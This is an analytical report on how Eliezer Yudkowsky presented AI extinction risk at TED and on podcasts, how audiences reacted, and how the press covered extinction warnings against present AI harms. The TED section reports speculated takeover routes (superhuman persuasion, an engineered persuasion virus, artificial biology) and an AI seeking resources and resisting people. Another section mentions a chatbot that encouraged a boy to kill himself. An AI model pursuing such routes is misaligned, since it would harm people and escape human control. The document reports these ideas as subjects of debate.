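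Chris Anderson, the head of TED, organized a session on AI for an audience of almost two thousand. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a commentary by someone who attended, describes the mood as a little anxious. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went first and demonstrated ChatGPT with some unreleased tools. Anderson asked him why there wasn't a huge risk of something truly terrible emerging as the systems grew. Brockman said OpenAI had feared people would use its technology to spread misinformation, but the most common abuse was Viagra spam. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, then called for an international body to regulate AI. Anderson had added Yudkowsky only days before the session, to bring in a more urgent voice.

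### Six minutes without slides

Yudkowsky began by saying that he had more or less founded the study of alignment two decades earlier, when nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on. He said he had done this so that people would be in less of a rush later, and added, "I consider myself to have failed." A profile in TIME (2023) called him one of the field's founders, which is a safer description.

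He then said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He described them as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers, which developers nudge towards better performance until they inexplicably start working. He said the companies would at some point produce something smarter than humanity. Nobody could calculate when, but his wild guess was after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT.

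To fit the time slot, Yudkowsky dropped most of his argument that an AI smarter than humans would be hostile. He didn't mention evolution, his main evidence on Bankless and in *AGI Ruin*. He gave the training problem one sentence, saying that rewarding a system with a thumbs up whenever things seem to go right doesn't produce a mind that still wants nice things once it is smarter than the people training it. Anyone who wanted more could search for his list of lethalities. He kept the Stockfish analogy and the claim that humanity gets no second attempt.

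He used the time he had saved to shift the burden of proof. He said there was no scientific consensus on how things would go well, no hope that had stood up to sceptical examination, and no engineering plan for survival that he could even criticise. Listeners only had to expect that things wouldn't work great on the first really critical try, he argued, even if they didn't believe his exact predictions.

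This was a sensible way to shorten the case, because a newcomer can accept it without having a view about neural networks. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's. There was no scientific consensus that things would go badly either, and the lack of a plan makes a dangerous project alarming but not almost certainly fatal. He still finished by saying that he expected everyone to die, and he gave the audience little argument beyond his word for the step from serious risk to near-certainty.

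His request, which he called his "best bad take", was the TIME proposal in slightly softer language. Countries in the agreement would have to risk "a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored data centre outside it. He dropped the words "airstrike" and "nuclear exchange", which had given hostile reporters their headlines, but a shooting conflict with a nuclear power would still carry the risk he had named in TIME.

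Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to adopt it. He said he was warning people anyway because it wasn't his place to decide alone that humanity would choose to die. "Maybe humanity wakes up one morning and decides to live," he said. He had a little hope because, from what he had heard, the argument was catching on faster with the general public than within the tech industry.

### The questions on stage

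Anderson asked for one or two ways in which an AI might get out of the internet and command physical resources. Yudkowsky compared the problem to sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People there might build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they didn't know the law that relates temperature and pressure. He said a superintelligence would likewise use laws we don't know. He then suggested a superhumanly persuasive AI, a synthetic virus that gave people a cold and left them easier to persuade, and artificial biology built from much stronger materials. He cited existing designs for artificial red blood cells as evidence that such materials were possible. The cells would use tiny sapphire vessels to carry a hundred times as much oxygen. He warned that the deeper he went, the harder he would be to follow.

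Anderson asked whether that was really likely. Yudkowsky replied, "Which part? That they're smarter than I am?" and pulled a face that made the audience laugh. Anderson had meant to ask why a machine without envy or anger would want to do such things. Yudkowsky said that almost any open-ended goal would lead a machine to do them. In his example, a system with the goal of getting more and more of something as pointless as tiny molecular squiggles would keep needing more material and energy, and people would be in its way.

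This is instrumental convergence, one of the two ideas that *AGI Ruin* takes as settled, and the TED audience heard it only because Anderson asked. Newcomers often get stuck at this step. It had puzzled one of the four friends who read the TIME article. A LessWrong member complained that most listeners to the Fridman interview would be new to the subject, and that Yudkowsky hadn't sufficiently explained why harmless-sounding goals lead a machine to seek resources and protect itself. A few sentences explaining this would probably have helped newcomers to the TED talk more than the reference to a list of lethalities.

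In his last question, Anderson said some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky could be "a very destructive figure", and asked whether anything was justifiable to stop the outcome Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky said he didn't think "anything" works. He said preventing that outcome required states and international agreements, backed by force against countries that hadn't signed as well as those that had. He had never proposed that individuals use violence, and he thought the "killer argument" against it was that it would fail.

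The TED audience thus heard the warning that the TIME article had left out. But when Anderson asked what was justifiable, Yudkowsky talked only about what would be effective. He didn't repeat what he had said on Twitter, that private violence would be wrong even if it worked, which would have been more reassuring to someone who already thought him dangerous.

### Laughter, a standing ovation and an early upload

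The audience laughed uneasily at several points in Yudkowsky's talk, and many stood to applaud at the end. Viewers on LessWrong disagreed about what the reactions meant. Some thought people were laughing to reassure themselves about something they didn't intend to act on. Others thought Yudkowsky was plainly being funny in places and hadn't had time to learn where to pause. One viewer found the applause disturbing after such a warning, while another took it as a sign that people wanted him to succeed.

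The laughter is weak evidence about his manner, because the same audience had laughed nervously at Brockman's remark about spam, according to MediaPost. The ovation is better evidence that he hadn't put the audience off. It doesn't show that he had convinced anyone, since people also stand for a speaker's courage or distress.

On 7 May, before TED had released the talk, *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (bayesed, 2023) shared a recording on LessWrong that a TEDx channel had put on YouTube. Volunteers run local TEDx events under licence from TED, and the talks have much less prestige than TED's own. Yudkowsky tweeted that his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" seemed to have gone up early. Commenters traced the channel to a group in India, and the video soon became private.

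The mix-up affected how people judged him. One LessWrong member mistook the recording for a TEDx talk and thought it was perhaps the worst they had ever seen, though they rated it much better than his other appearances. Others worried that outsiders would dismiss him because of the label.

TED released the official version, Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), on 11 July. TED's catalogue lists it at 10 minutes 32 seconds, and Anderson's questions take up nearly half of that. Although TED wanted an urgent speaker, its title and description made his forecast sound less certain. Yudkowsky had told the audience that he expected everyone to die, but the description of this "fiery talk" gives its message as "superintelligent AI could probably kill us all". A LessWrong reader who disliked the question in the title guessed that Yudkowsky would have preferred a plain statement.

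### Jargon and assumed knowledge

Nearly all the evidence on how people reacted to Yudkowsky's manner, then and later, comes from one online poll and from forum comments, many of them on LessWrong. The commenters had chosen to write, and many had followed him for years. When they said he would put strangers off, they were mostly guessing.

The fullest complaint about jargon came from a listener who already agreed with most of Yudkowsky's argument. On 8 May, EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, released its interview with Yudkowsky. The listener called it a train wreck in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on the debate forum The Motte. By this account, Roberts asked why AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky asked him to explain why it wouldn't, so that he could find flaws in the explanation. Roberts had no strong argument to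 offer, and the pattern repeated itself. The listener thought Yudkowsky should have been using Roberts to reach a huge audience instead of trying to demolish him, and that he must have sounded like a crank to anyone new to him.

The method makes some sense when talking to one person. Yudkowsky had told the TED audience that people find so many ways to imagine a good outcome that he couldn't refute them all even in 20 minutes, and asking which of these hopes a person holds saves time. On a podcast, though, thousands of listeners may hold a different one, and until they have heard the case for doom they have no reason to think that hope needs defending. Another contributor to the thread made the point more harshly, saying that Yudkowsky's argument lacks specifics and leaves everyone else to prove him wrong.

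The disappointed listener advised Yudkowsky to prepare a five-minute explanation using only words an average member of Congress would know, and to test it on people who had never heard of him and knew no mathematics or programming. He could then fill in gaps as the host found them. The listener thought Yudkowsky had done this well with Patel, who knew more and asked better questions.

That comparison supports the most common defence, that the interviewers were the problem. A second EconTalk listener thought Roberts's interviews were always underwhelming and that he didn't know enough science to argue back. Several people made similar complaints about Fridman, who changed the subject just as Yudkowsky was getting to his conclusions. They were referring to the long exchange about the human in the aliens' box. But one of them said that people who get frustrated with others for not understanding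 are often just boring them, and admitted to the same fault. Another suggested that Yudkowsky could have offered Fridman a few possible answers to choose from and moved on.

Patel was an unusually well-prepared interviewer. Few hosts have read the literature, so a spokesperson who needs a host like Patel will fail with most of them. For someone trying to reach the general public, it hardly matters whose fault the bad interviews were.

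A better defence is that the material is hard for anyone to explain. One forum member had studied it for over a year and still couldn't get the point across to friends in a university IT faculty. If well-informed people fail even with technical friends in private, a more gifted speaker might have had the same difficulties on air as Yudkowsky.

### Analogies and science fiction

Critics also said that he answered questions with analogies when he should have given reasons. One wanted him to state the basic claims plainly and drop the futuristic metaphors. This critic had recently explained the danger to their father, beginning with misaligned AI and the limits of current methods. Their father concluded that it was risky to give powerful tools to people with different values, which is a different worry. The critic got the point across by saying that people building a highway don't hate the ants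 in an anthill in their way but simply don't care about them.

The critic took this to mean that an analogy helps when it supports a precise point. The story also suggests that the plain version had failed to get the point across and the analogy had succeeded, which weakens the complaint. When Adams brought up ants on Bankless, Yudkowsky moved on to his sphere of possible minds, which is much harder to picture. His problem may have been more that he used the wrong analogies than that he used too many. One commenter wanted him to give up insider terms like "paperclip maximizer" and "squiggle maximizer" (names for an imaginary AI that turns everything into some trivial object), but still thought the Stockfish comparison was effective, because people already know how easily they lose to a computer.

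The same commenter found nanotechnology distracting and too much like science fiction. They suggested nearer dangers: an engineered virus, a market crash that ended in nuclear war, an AI that blackmailed important people, or an attack on nuclear facilities like the one by Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Others thought the TED talk needed *more* specific scenarios, though one of them acknowledged that an audience might then focus on whether that particular scenario could happen.

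Replacing Yudkowsky's examples with nearer dangers would make him easier to believe, but it would also change his claim. Most of those dangers could kill an enormous number of people and still leave survivors. He was predicting that nobody would survive, so he needed technology that could reach everyone. He seems to have known that this technology sounded far-fetched, since he left it out of his TED talk and described it only when Anderson asked.

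### Condescension, distress and sincerity

The LessWrong member who had thought the TED recording was a bad TEDx talk wrote the most serious criticism of Yudkowsky's manner in 2023. They said that they loved him and were in the field because of him, and that they had been afraid to voice this criticism in the community. They thought that he was not a good public speaker and that it would be devastating to have him as the movement's public face. They said he should improve quickly or step aside for more talented speakers.

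Another member answered that the audience had given him a standing ovation because he seemed genuine. He showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and didn't appear to be seeking status. The member argued that people expect a scientist who warns of disaster to be awkward. A skilful speaker could make the ideas sound more respectable, but would also give listeners reason to suspect an ulterior motive, and might have to fake a lack of polish to get the same reception. The member suggested using both kinds of speaker.

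The critic called this an excellent point and partly conceded. They now thought it was condescension that set people against a speaker, and this talk, unlike every other presentation of his they had seen, didn't sound condescending. The short format and some coaching might have fixed the problem. They still thought he needed to learn not to sound hostile in conversation.

This exchange is more useful than most because it separates distress from contempt, which complaints about "bad delivery" usually lump together. Visible distress may help a speaker who predicts disaster, since calm would seem odd in someone who believed the prediction. Contempt for a questioner can't help in the same way. TED may have gone better than the podcasts because a scripted talk leaves the speaker nobody to be short with.

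Another commenter said the talk's "hysteric vibes" were terribly justified but did damage anyway. They would have preferred Yudkowsky to make eye contact, speak in a slow, deep voice, and seem to be leading or grieving. He had given readers of "Death with Dignity" nearly the same advice. Another viewer thought he was at his best when he sounded angry. These viewers disagreed about whether he should be calmer or angrier, and none of them had tested either approach on an audience.

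Listeners disagreed in a similar way about what Yudkowsky's sincerity proved. A Fridman listener who rejects many of his views pointed out that nobody will be left to praise him if he is right, and that it will probably be obvious if he is wrong, which made him look selfless. Someone replied that the forecast couldn't fail within Yudkowsky's lifetime, and that it had brought him influence that no mainstream opinion would have. The replier thought he was sincere, and the reply doesn't show otherwise, but it does mean that he had less to lose from the prediction than it seems.

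### Did he turn people against the cause?

The LessWrong critic mainly feared polarization. They argued that Yudkowsky made people want to find reasons to disagree, and that those people would then notice only the counterarguments. The critic thought this would be hard to undo, and that governments would have no basis for acting if half the experts came to think regulation was a terrible idea. The critic had often heard commentators bring up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious irritation, but had not heard them talk that way about Hinton, the late physicist Stephen Hawking, or Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute.

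A second member had the opposite impression, that Yudkowsky says what he thinks while avoiding divisive statements, and that Hinton makes remarks with clear party-political leanings. This member asked whether the critic had a comparison case showing what the reaction would have been without Yudkowsky. The critic said they had meant division over AI itself, not between political parties, and granted that Yudkowsky was the loudest voice and would attract more anger for that reason alone. They still thought the pattern was stronger than loudness could explain.

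Another problem with the comparison, besides loudness, is that Hinton and Tegmark made less extreme forecasts and asked for less, so people had less to be angry about. Someone who reads that an AI researcher would risk a war to stop AI may get angry without ever hearing him speak. The critic's observation could therefore be accurate without being evidence about delivery.

A few people on the thread welcomed the prospect of a fight. One suggested making AI safety a matter of tribal loyalty, which might slow the technology for long enough, and another wanted a tangible villain. The critic replied that irritated AI companies would then push ahead out of spite. This disagreement is about strategy and would arise whoever the speaker was.

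Yudkowsky answered complaints about his manner in a forum reply. He wrote that the main plan was for other people to talk to "those sorts of audiences", but he saw a plausible benefit in having one person speak plainly. He also said he was too tired to offer a polite version of himself and would stop talking if readers insisted on one. A disappointed reader replied that they had thought public outreach was one of MIRI's goals and, to some extent, Yudkowsky's.

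His plan is a reasonable division of labour, because one blunt speaker does little harm if audiences also hear from several patient ones. But it depends on podcast hosts and editors, who choose their own guests and had often wanted Yudkowsky in 2023. He continued to receive and accept their invitations.

### The Ezra Klein interview

In October 2025, a month after his book with Soares came out, Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist with a large audience. Klein had long taken extinction risk more seriously than most mainstream commentators. He pointed out that developers can already get their systems to do roughly what people want most of the time, and that they can give feedback and correct each new system a little at a time. He asked why that wouldn't be enough.

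Many of Yudkowsky's supporters thought he handled this badly. One wrote on LessWrong that they had spent most of the episode tearing their hair out because Yudkowsky kept using analogies with no obvious connection to the question. A friend of theirs who likes Klein had told them, unprompted, that he was lost. Another listener thought Yudkowsky sounded too disdainful of Klein's suggestion to engage with it, but admitted to not knowing what he was thinking. Readers reported that popular comments under the video called him confusing and too technical.

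One listener found one of Yudkowsky's examples especially revealing. Yudkowsky mentioned a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to make the point that nobody had programmed it to do so. The boy had died, and a viewer thought Yudkowsky should hear from the parents, who were suing. The listener remarked that most people would have begun with the death, but Yudkowsky used it only as evidence for an abstract point.

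One supporter, who had heard only part of the episode, was impressed at first and credited his media training. Another said he did much better in long interviews, where he had time to learn how the host thought, and that he was good at asking interviewers to play an escaped AI, which brought the book's fictional scenario to life. This suggests that the format was part of the problem. But a lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because TED had given him six minutes and people who disliked his podcasts thought he had done relatively well there. Another difference is that he had written the TED talk in advance, whereas Klein could interrupt him.

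Some of the complaints were about substance. One admirer of the book found Klein's case reasonable and Yudkowsky's reply poorly supported, then listed what Yudkowsky could have said: you can't retrain a superintelligence that is already more powerful than you, and nobody knows how to build a capable system that will let people switch it off. Both points are in his earlier writing, but most of Klein's audience didn't know it well enough to supply the missing steps. Of all the evidence on delivery, this is the clearest case of a relevant argument not reaching listeners.

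### The plea that he stop appearing

In May 2026 an anonymous opponent paid 10,000 dollars to debate Yudkowsky. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast on AI extinction, announced the debate with delight in *who paid 10000 to debate yudkowsky*. He put it on a separate YouTube channel that he had started about 20 years earlier, and stressed that the channel had nothing to do with the word "doom". The opponent went by the username 47F and claimed to be the director of an AI laboratory. According to a catalogue on Play Podcasts, Shapira directed his listeners to the debate on 5 May and discussed the aftermath with them on 8 May.

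Within days a member of LessWrong published *Please Be Serious*, which ends by asking Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances. The essay describes an opponent who interrupted, yelled and swore. It concedes that Yudkowsky may have seemed sane by comparison, but argues that he should never have agreed to take part, because well-known people protect their reputations by choosing carefully whom they appear with. He had also worn a steampunk costume with a hat and goggles. The essay argues that because he has no degree and didn't finish high school, he can't risk looking eccentric as well. The author wanted him to keep writing and suggested Soares as a better speaker.

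Some of this is hard to dispute, since the debate gave an anonymous man a well-known opponent to shout at, and nobody learned much. But it had only about 17,000 views when one reader checked, so it probably did little harm. A commenter on the Substack newsletter defenderofthebasic didn't think Yudkowsky's clothes had spoiled the debate. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky could have had a serious conversation in kaleidoscope glasses, but that his opponent had come with prepared nicknames and puns and no intention of having one.

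The essay's evidence about the general public was a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of Sam Harris, whose podcast had featured Yudkowsky in 2018. Of 571 respondents, 300 (52.5 percent) said people should not take Yudkowsky seriously. The author thought this was the best evidence anyone had. A defender replied that 45 percent was a good result for someone with such an alarming message. The author objected that people can take him seriously without agreeing with him, and the poll was only about taking him seriously.

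The author is right about the wording, but the poll is weak evidence. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be just under half. This sample wasn't random, because it consisted of forum members who chose to answer. Respondents also weren't asked about any other speaker, so we can't tell whether they would have taken Soares more seriously, as the proposal to replace Yudkowsky assumes.

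The defender was willing to bet that a poll would put him in the top tenth of the population for public speaking. The author asked whether the defender wanted to run one and bet on it, but the defender declined, so neither of them tested their factual disagreement.

One reader pointed out that founding a well-known nonprofit and writing a widely read book are far rarer credentials than a college degree. That is true, but strangers see a hat before they learn about either accomplishment. Another reader applied the demand for seriousness to the author too, saying that AI-generated pictures in blog posts also make the movement look bad.

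Several readers defended his clothes. One thought it authoritarian to tell people how to dress. Another granted that ordinary clothes would help a little with the public, but wouldn't ask a tired man in his forties who expects the world to end to give up harmless fun. A third argued that modern audiences are sick of trained professionals and might trust someone less polished, but admitted having no proof. A fourth, in the longest reply, compared him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric founder of the free software movement. That movement also had respectable public spokesmen at the same time, and the reader argued that each kind of speaker attracts people the other would miss. The author doubted that it made sense to try to win over steampunk enthusiasts.

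The essay also quotes Yudkowsky on his clothes. If they ever started to look like the difference between death and life, he wrote, "then perhaps I will, or more likely simply withdraw from public view". The author took him to mean that humanity is probably doomed anyway, so his reputation doesn't matter. His words support a milder reading, that he doubts his clothes make much difference and would act if he thought they did. That is still a strange standard for him in particular, because by his own idea of "dignity" even a small gain in the odds is worth having, and a plain jacket costs very little. If he believes clothes affect whether people listen at all, he shouldn't wait until they decide the outcome.

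### What would settle it

Yudkowsky's real appearances always combined his manner with his forecast, and most smoother speakers also made milder predictions. To measure the effects of manner and forecast separately, researchers would have to vary each one independently. They could write one script that says AI will almost certainly kill everyone and another that says there is a serious risk, film Yudkowsky and another speaker delivering both, and show each participant one of the four videos at random. Suppose average support for a ban on superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 100, came out like this (the numbers are invented).

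| Script | Yudkowsky | Other speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain doom | 40 | 44 |
| Serious risk | 50 | 54 |

Here the speaker accounts for 4 points and the message for 10. Someone comparing Yudkowsky's actual talks with a milder expert's would see 40 against 54, and might blame his delivery for the whole 14-point gap. Most of the forum debate relied on such comparisons.

Detecting a small speaker effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, would take about 3,100 participants across the four videos if researchers wanted the usual 80 percent chance of finding an effect that exists. They would need about four times as many to detect a difference of the same size in how much polish helps each script. They would also want people who had never heard of Yudkowsky, since anyone else would already have an opinion of him.

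This design would measure the effect of the whole person, including his voice, clothes and reputation. To test the clothes or the condescension alone, the researchers would have to change only that and keep the speaker and the words the same. For example, an actor could record the same answers twice, once politely and once rudely.

Averages would also miss the polarization that the LessWrong critic feared. If everyone starts at 50 and a video moves half of them to 30 and the other half to 70, average support hasn't changed, but the audience has split. Researchers would also have to compare the spread of answers. They would need to ask again some weeks later too, because irritation with a speaker may fade before or after memory of the argument does.

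Even then, the participants would have watched only because researchers showed them a video. Outside a study, people choose what to watch and share, and Yudkowsky's bluntness may attract viewers whom a more agreeable speaker would never reach. Researchers could account for this by letting some participants choose from several clips and share them with friends, then measuring what the friends believe.

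## How did the press cover the warnings, and did they crowd out present harms?

People who never watched Yudkowsky could still read in the news in the spring of 2023 that AI might end humanity. The biggest stories were about scientists and company heads. Those who gave estimates of the danger mostly put it far lower than he did. Other researchers objected that such warnings drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

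### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, 75, who had left his post as a vice president and engineering fellow at Google. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* reports that he wanted to speak freely about AI's threat to society and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton denied that he had left to criticize Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he tweeted that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly.

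Reporters emphasized different fears. Fortune (2023) opened by saying that Hinton regretted his work because people could misuse AI, and quoted him on the difficulty of stopping "bad actors". DW mentioned convincing hoaxes, but also his view that scientists should make sure they can control AI before expanding it further.

These are separate dangers. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions, and governments can try to keep the technology away from such people. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine itself has the wrong goals, so it could do harm even if nobody intended any. Fortune's opening covered only misuse, although the man whose warning it reported was worried about both.

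### One sentence, several stories

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement. Its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he had kept it to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies.

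The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". That sounds like a claim about how large the danger is, but the signers had said only that both dangers deserve priority. The release also detailed the credentials of signers, including Hinton and Bengio, who are the two most cited computer scientists, and the people who wrote the standard AI textbook. Nobody from MIRI appeared on its list of notable names.

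In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) told New York Times readers that AI "might one day" pose an existential threat. He named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic first, then Hinton and Bengio, and noted that LeCun hadn't signed. He found it unusual that people racing to build a technology were also calling it gravely dangerous. He added that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining" how AI would cause disruption on the scale they feared.

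Other reporters described the statement differently. In the ABC News report *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, Zahn (2023) wrote of a "threat of mass extinction", a phrase that usually means the loss of many species at once. In the Associated Press report *Experts*, O'Brien (2023) linked the statement to worries about AI systems "outsmarting humans and running wild". Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it "yet another warning" and then discussed the March pause letter.

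The most skeptical of these reports was the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). It explained Hinton's concerns with the same quotation about "bad actors" that Fortune had used, then turned to the motives behind the campaign. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had noted that the center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then helped shape the laws. Times columnist Brian Merchant had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

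People had reason to suspect the executives, who could gain from making their products sound powerful or from rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Those incentives don't explain why Hinton, who had just given up his job, or professors with no company to promote would sign. Nor can we tell from people's motives whether the danger is real. Motives matter here because reporters treated the executives as authorities, and a warning is better evidence when the speaker loses something by giving it.

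Roose and the Los Angeles Times both presented a disagreement between people who thought extinction possible and people who thought it far-fetched. Neither told readers that some people in the debate considered extinction almost certain, so the worried side looked more united than it was.

Interviews gave scientists more room to explain themselves. *We've reached a turning point with AI, expert says*, by Chia and Cianciolo, is a written interview with Stuart Russell, one of the two textbook authors who had signed the statement. CNN (2023) published it the day after the statement. Russell wanted researchers to rebuild AI on a different foundation so that people could be sure of controlling it, though this wouldn't stop malicious people from using it. He also feared that people would come to depend on machines and lose the incentive to learn, which he called "another form of catastrophe". The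 interview was still alarming, but Russell was describing a control problem that researchers might solve, and people would survive the dependence on machines that he feared.

In July the Washington Post published a report on student interest in the subject, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, quotes its description of extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He objects that leading scientists share the concern, and that Russell, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, is a long way from the fringes. The Post's phrase fairly describes where the idea developed, but by then people well outside the fringes took it seriously, although near-certain doom was still a fringe position.

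### How "doomer" and "p(doom)" reached general readers

The word "doomer" appears once in Roose's article, in a quotation from Hendrycks, who said people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" in the field. He meant that many researchers were privately worried. But his remark put everyone with serious concerns in the same group as Yudkowsky, even people who thought AI would probably turn out well.

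By March 2024, the word "doomer" was familiar enough for The New Yorker to use it in a headline. *O.K., DOOMER* took its title from "OK boomer", a dismissive reply to older people. It explained that pessimists were called AI safetyists or decelerationists, or AI doomers when they were feeling especially panicky. Used this way, the label describes a mood and doesn't indicate how likely the person thinks doom is.

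"P(doom)" should have made the differences clearer, because each person gives their own number. Neither Roose nor the Los Angeles Times used the term in their reports on the statement, but the New York Times devoted a column to it in December 2023. Its meaning changed as it spread. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, write that people now use "p(doom)" for a 5 percent median from a survey of machine-learning researchers. Used that way, the term no longer shows that one person's figure may be 0.01 percent and another's 99 percent.

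### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the negative effects of AI mentioned in each article and sort them into categories. The model found at least one negative effect in each of 16,312 articles, and an article could count in several categories.

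| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

That makes about 1,180 articles on existential risk, less than 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles in the full sample. Societal risks appeared seven times as often. If talk of extinction crowded out other worries in the news, it did so with a very small share of the coverage.

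The model made mistakes, but probably not enough to overturn this. The researchers kept only categories in which it had found at least 70 percent of the examples that human readers found. In some of those categories, the human readers agreed with only 60-odd percent of the examples it picked. As a rough check, if 40 percent of the existential cases were wrong and the model missed none, the true share would be about 4 percent. If every case was right but it missed 30 percent, the share would be about 10 percent.

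The sample is a bigger problem because paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving almost three quarters of the articles they wanted. Subscription newspapers may therefore be underrepresented. The researchers also give a single figure for almost three years, which could hide a sharp peak in the spring of 2023. Their category includes loss of control over AI that leads to war, so it doesn't measure how many articles described doom as nearly certain.

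Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of these articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent, a modest difference. The two sides may have differed more in what they meant by AI safety. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of six countries, found that left-leaning American outlets tended to write about systems that work badly, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users can easily break. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI becoming capable enough to cause mass harm or extinction. The study gives examples but no count, so it only suggests that extinction was becoming a partisan subject.

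### The charge of distraction

The worry that dramatic scenarios distract people is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, one scholar said that the stories in books by Tegmark and Bostrom were easy to talk about, but that this didn't mean they described the greatest risk.

The objection became prominent with the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors rejected the campaign. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

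In a joint reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group founded by the paper's co-author Timnit Gebru, the authors listed what they thought the letter ignored:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to build their products
- synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute the supply of information
- a few people are gaining more power, which worsens inequality

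They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces responsibility, because people who think of the machine as an agent may blame it for harm that its makers caused. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and would hold them accountable for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

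The point about responsibility is good, and it applies to some of Yudkowsky's language, since he often describes AI as an alien with plans of its own. But the reply overstates the letter's omissions. It agrees with the letter's proposal to mark synthetic media so that people can recognize it, then claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, including synthetic media.

More critics spoke out after Hinton's interview and the extinction statement. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, answered Hinton by urging people to recognize when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on the problems of today. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction scenario "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In Scientific American, Emily Bender, who had also co-written the paper, and Alex Hanna argued for putting real harms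 first and complained that too much AI research came from companies or from academics with industry funding.

The best-known statement was a June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Price quotes the editors as writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

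The critics claimed that the danger was imaginary or too uncertain to act on, that warning of it served the companies' interests, and that the warnings distracted from present harms. The last claim does not depend on the other two, because the warnings could draw attention away from those harms even if the danger were real and everyone who warned of it were honest. In the magazine Noema that July, Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that this could happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

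Price replied mainly to the first claim. He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill eight billion, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He argues that Nature's editors couldn't have had the evidence to dismiss the risk of extinction with that much confidence, though he doesn't claim that AI will kill everyone.

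This is a strong answer to anyone who ignores the risk because it is unproven. It also means that Yudkowsky's near-certainty isn't needed to justify attention to extinction, since a 1 percent chance would be far above Price's limit. But it doesn't tell us how to divide limited time. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *f* the fraction of the risk that some extra effort would remove. The effort is worth its cost *c* if

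*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*

Price's principle concerns *p* and *L*. A critic could accept both of his figures and still prefer to work on biased hiring software, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make *f* more than tiny for extinction. The critic would be right to ask about *f*, but it would have to be very small to justify that preference when the loss is so large.

Others denied that people had to choose. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. Hendrycks had likewise said in the center's press release that the harms people were already suffering needed attention. Some of the demands overlap. A law that made companies disclose how they build their models, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on Stochastic Parrots wanted, would also help researchers looking for dangerous abilities.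 Yudkowsky's proposal overlaps less, because a ban on large training runs would do little about a biased system already in use.

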